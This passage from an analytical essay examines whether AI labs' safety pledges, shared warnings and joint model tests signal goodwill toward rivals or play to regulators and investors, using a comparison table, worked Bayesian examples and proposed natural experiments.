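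Consistency is better evidence that a lab believes its own warnings than that it is addressing rivals. Warnings to investors are also partly a legal routine. A company can also mislead without contradicting itself. Rosenstock observes that companies often publicise a good score on one measure and omit a poor score on a related one, so each audience may hear only true statements and still get a different impression.

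### The cases compared

In the table, "yes" means a feature points towards rivals or low enmity. "Joint" means the parties acted together, so there was no separate response to observe. A question mark means the evidence is missing or too mixed to judge.

| Case | Rival knew first | Costs hostile sender more | Gives up an edge | Rival can check and match | Follows rival's move | Lasts without reward | Rival responds | Same to all |
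|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No | Yes |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Partly | ? |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | No | No | No | No | No | ? | Joint | ? |
| Anthropic's unreleased chatbot, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Yes | No | ? |
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Joint | ? |
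| Anthropic's message through recruits | No | No | Partly | Partly | ? | ? | Partly | ? |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's model tests, 2025 | Partly | No | No | Yes | ? | ? | Joint | Partly |
| Warnings shared through the Forum | Yes | Partly | Partly | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Calls to slow down, September 2026 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | Too early | Joint | ? |
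| Exchange of loss figures, late 2026 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Too early | Yes | ? |
| Cryptography statement, December 2026 | No | No | Partly | No | No | Too early | Joint | ? |

No case has a "yes" for more than three of the eight features. In nearly all the cases, the sender could gain some reward from outsiders, and in most, a shared danger would explain the act about as well as goodwill would. The last column has the most gaps because outsiders rarely learn what a company tells its rivals or investors in private.

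Acts that one party chose for itself show these features more often than statements that several parties signed. Responsible Care, the two White House pledges and the cryptography statement do not get a "yes" for any feature, as one would expect when the terms have to suit every signatory.

Publicity matters less than one might expect. Gorbachev announced his troop cuts at the United Nations, and hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew about the chatbot it was holding back, but both acts gave up something a hostile sender would have wanted to keep. The main difference is that NATO governments could watch tanks leave East Germany, while OpenAI couldn't see what Anthropic had withheld. There are also decades of later evidence about the Cold War cases, but four of the AI cases were less than three months old in early December 2026.

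Some features are much easier to fake than others, so adding up the entries in a row would be a mistake. Rosenstock compares a gazelle's leap with a poisonous frog's bright colours. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't copy it. But harmless frogs can have bright colours too. Giving up a real competitive advantage is closer to the gazelle's leap, while telling a rival first is closer to the frog's colours, since any lab can arrange a private call.

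If observers start rewarding the features themselves, labs will also learn to display them. Rosenstock recounts how a British colonial government offered a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed the snakes. Labs that knew they would get credit for private talks could hold more of them and make sure reporters found out.

### Combining the clues

Suppose an observer starts at even odds on whether a lab has low enmity, then learns two things about it. The numbers are illustrative.

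The lab first signs a pledge that every other leading lab also signs. A low-enmity lab would certainly sign and a high-enmity lab would sign 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.05. Later, the lab gives a rival a cheap fix for a fault that has been driving away the rival's customers. This angers the lab's own investors, who sell shares. A low-enmity lab would give the fix 60% of the time and a high-enmity lab 15% of the time, a ratio of 4. Starting from even odds, multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 4.2 to 1, or an 81% probability that the lab is low-enmity, and nearly all of that change comes from the fix.

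The observer then hears that the lab sent engineers to help install the fix, and that its chief executive praised the rival. Suppose each of these, on its own, would also have a ratio of 4. Multiplying by 4 twice more would overstate the evidence, because a lab that has decided to give away a fix will probably do both, whatever its enmity. Among labs that gave the fix away, perhaps 90% of low-enmity labs and 75% of high-enmity labs would send engineers, a ratio of only 1.2. Among those that also sent engineers, perhaps 88% of low-enmity labs and 80% of high-enmity labs would praise the rival, a ratio of 1.1.

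| Evidence | Combined ratio | Belief in low enmity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Pledge | 1.05 | 51% |
| Pledge and fix | 4.2 | 81% |
| All four clues, allowing for overlap | 5.5 | 85% |
| All four clues, treated as independent | 67 | 98.5% |

An observer who treats the clues as independent will think there is a 1.5% chance that the lab is hostile, when the correct figure is about 15%.

Real clues overlap in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores for keeping the 2023 commitments, and that companies which signed early tended to score higher. A large, closely watched lab with a big policy staff is likely to join the Forum, sign early and score well, so counting these as three separate signs of goodwill could overstate the evidence.

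Sceptics can also make the mistake of counting related facts as separate evidence. The calls to slow down in September 2026 came shortly before an election and a share sale, while Congress was considering AI bills. Suppose an observer starts at even odds of low enmity, and each fact halves those odds. Counting all three lowers the probability of low enmity to 11%. If they amount to a single clue, that the labs spoke during a busy autumn, the probability is 33%.

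### If conduct improves, does motive matter?

While a regulator is watching, a lab that tests its models thoroughly to impress that regulator protects the public just as well as one that does so out of goodwill. Where enforcement is reliable, rivals can also depend on the lab without knowing its motives.

The difference appears when the outside reward falls. In the earlier example of a lab acting in front of a rival and a government, both types of lab act if the government's reward is 6, but only the low-enmity lab continues if the reward falls to 1. A rival that had relied on their identical records would be unprepared for the high-enmity lab to stop.

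The reward can also stop influencing a lab that no longer needs it. Yoder warns that a weak state's cooperation is a poor guide to how it will act once it is strong and other states can no longer constrain it. Patell and Guest expect powerful AI to make this problem worse. A lab that behaves well because it needs government contracts and investors may stop behaving well if its models make it so rich that it no longer needs them.

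Motive can matter even before the reward ends, because outside rewards sometimes make conduct look better while increasing the danger. In Ding's model, a safety warning helps defenders but may lead a rival to accelerate. A lab with no outside reward will publish a warning only if it expects the warning to lower the overall risk of an accident, because it bears the consequences itself. Subsidies weaken this check. In one numerical example, the best subsidy is 1.725, which lowers the probability of an accident by 0.039 percentage points compared with no warnings. At 6.25, labs publish far more warnings, but every warning makes the rival accelerate, and the probability of an accident rises by 0.077 percentage points.

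### Can anyone separate the audiences?

Companies nearly always have several audiences in mind when they act, and may not know themselves which one mattered most. An observer only needs to estimate how much each audience influenced the act, which is possible when one of them changes suddenly.

Suppose American labs share 20 safety findings a month with one another while Congress is considering a strict AI bill. After the bill dies for reasons unrelated to the labs, they share 14 a month. Over the same period, labs in a country with no such bill go from 20 findings a month to 18. The American labs would probably have cut back by about 2 anyway, so the bill accounted for roughly 4 of the original 20. The labs might have shared the other 16 because of rivals, customers or a shared danger.

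The change of government in January 2025 was a natural experiment of this kind. Biden's executive order ended, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' voluntary commitments. Their scores cover information published up to 31 December 2024, less than three weeks before the change. Asking the same 30 questions about the companies' conduct in 2025 would show which practices they kept up without White House pressure. California and the European Union were still scrutinizing the companies, so the result would measure the influence of one government, not of regulators in general.

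California Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 was another natural experiment. The bill would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Sixteen days after the veto, Anthropic published the revised safety policy with its exception for less careful rivals. The veto probably didn't prompt the revision, because a company is unlikely to rewrite a long policy in sixteen days. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which changes they will count and how soon after the event they must occur.

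Share sales can help show whether labs are cooperating mainly to impress new investors or to send a signal to rivals. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, while Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports. If new investors are the main audience, Anthropic should lose interest in cooperating first, and OpenAI should follow after its own sale. If rivals matter more, the sales should make little difference.

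A lab can also test whether a rival shares safety findings out of goodwill. Yoder suggests that a state unsure of a rising power's aims could pull back from one region, which would give the rising power less reason to hide them. A lab could similarly promise to keep sending its rival one kind of safety finding for six months, whether or not it received any in return. A rival that had been sharing only to receive the lab's findings could then stop and still receive them. If it continued, the lab would have better evidence of goodwill, although the rival might still be protecting its reputation or a shared interest.
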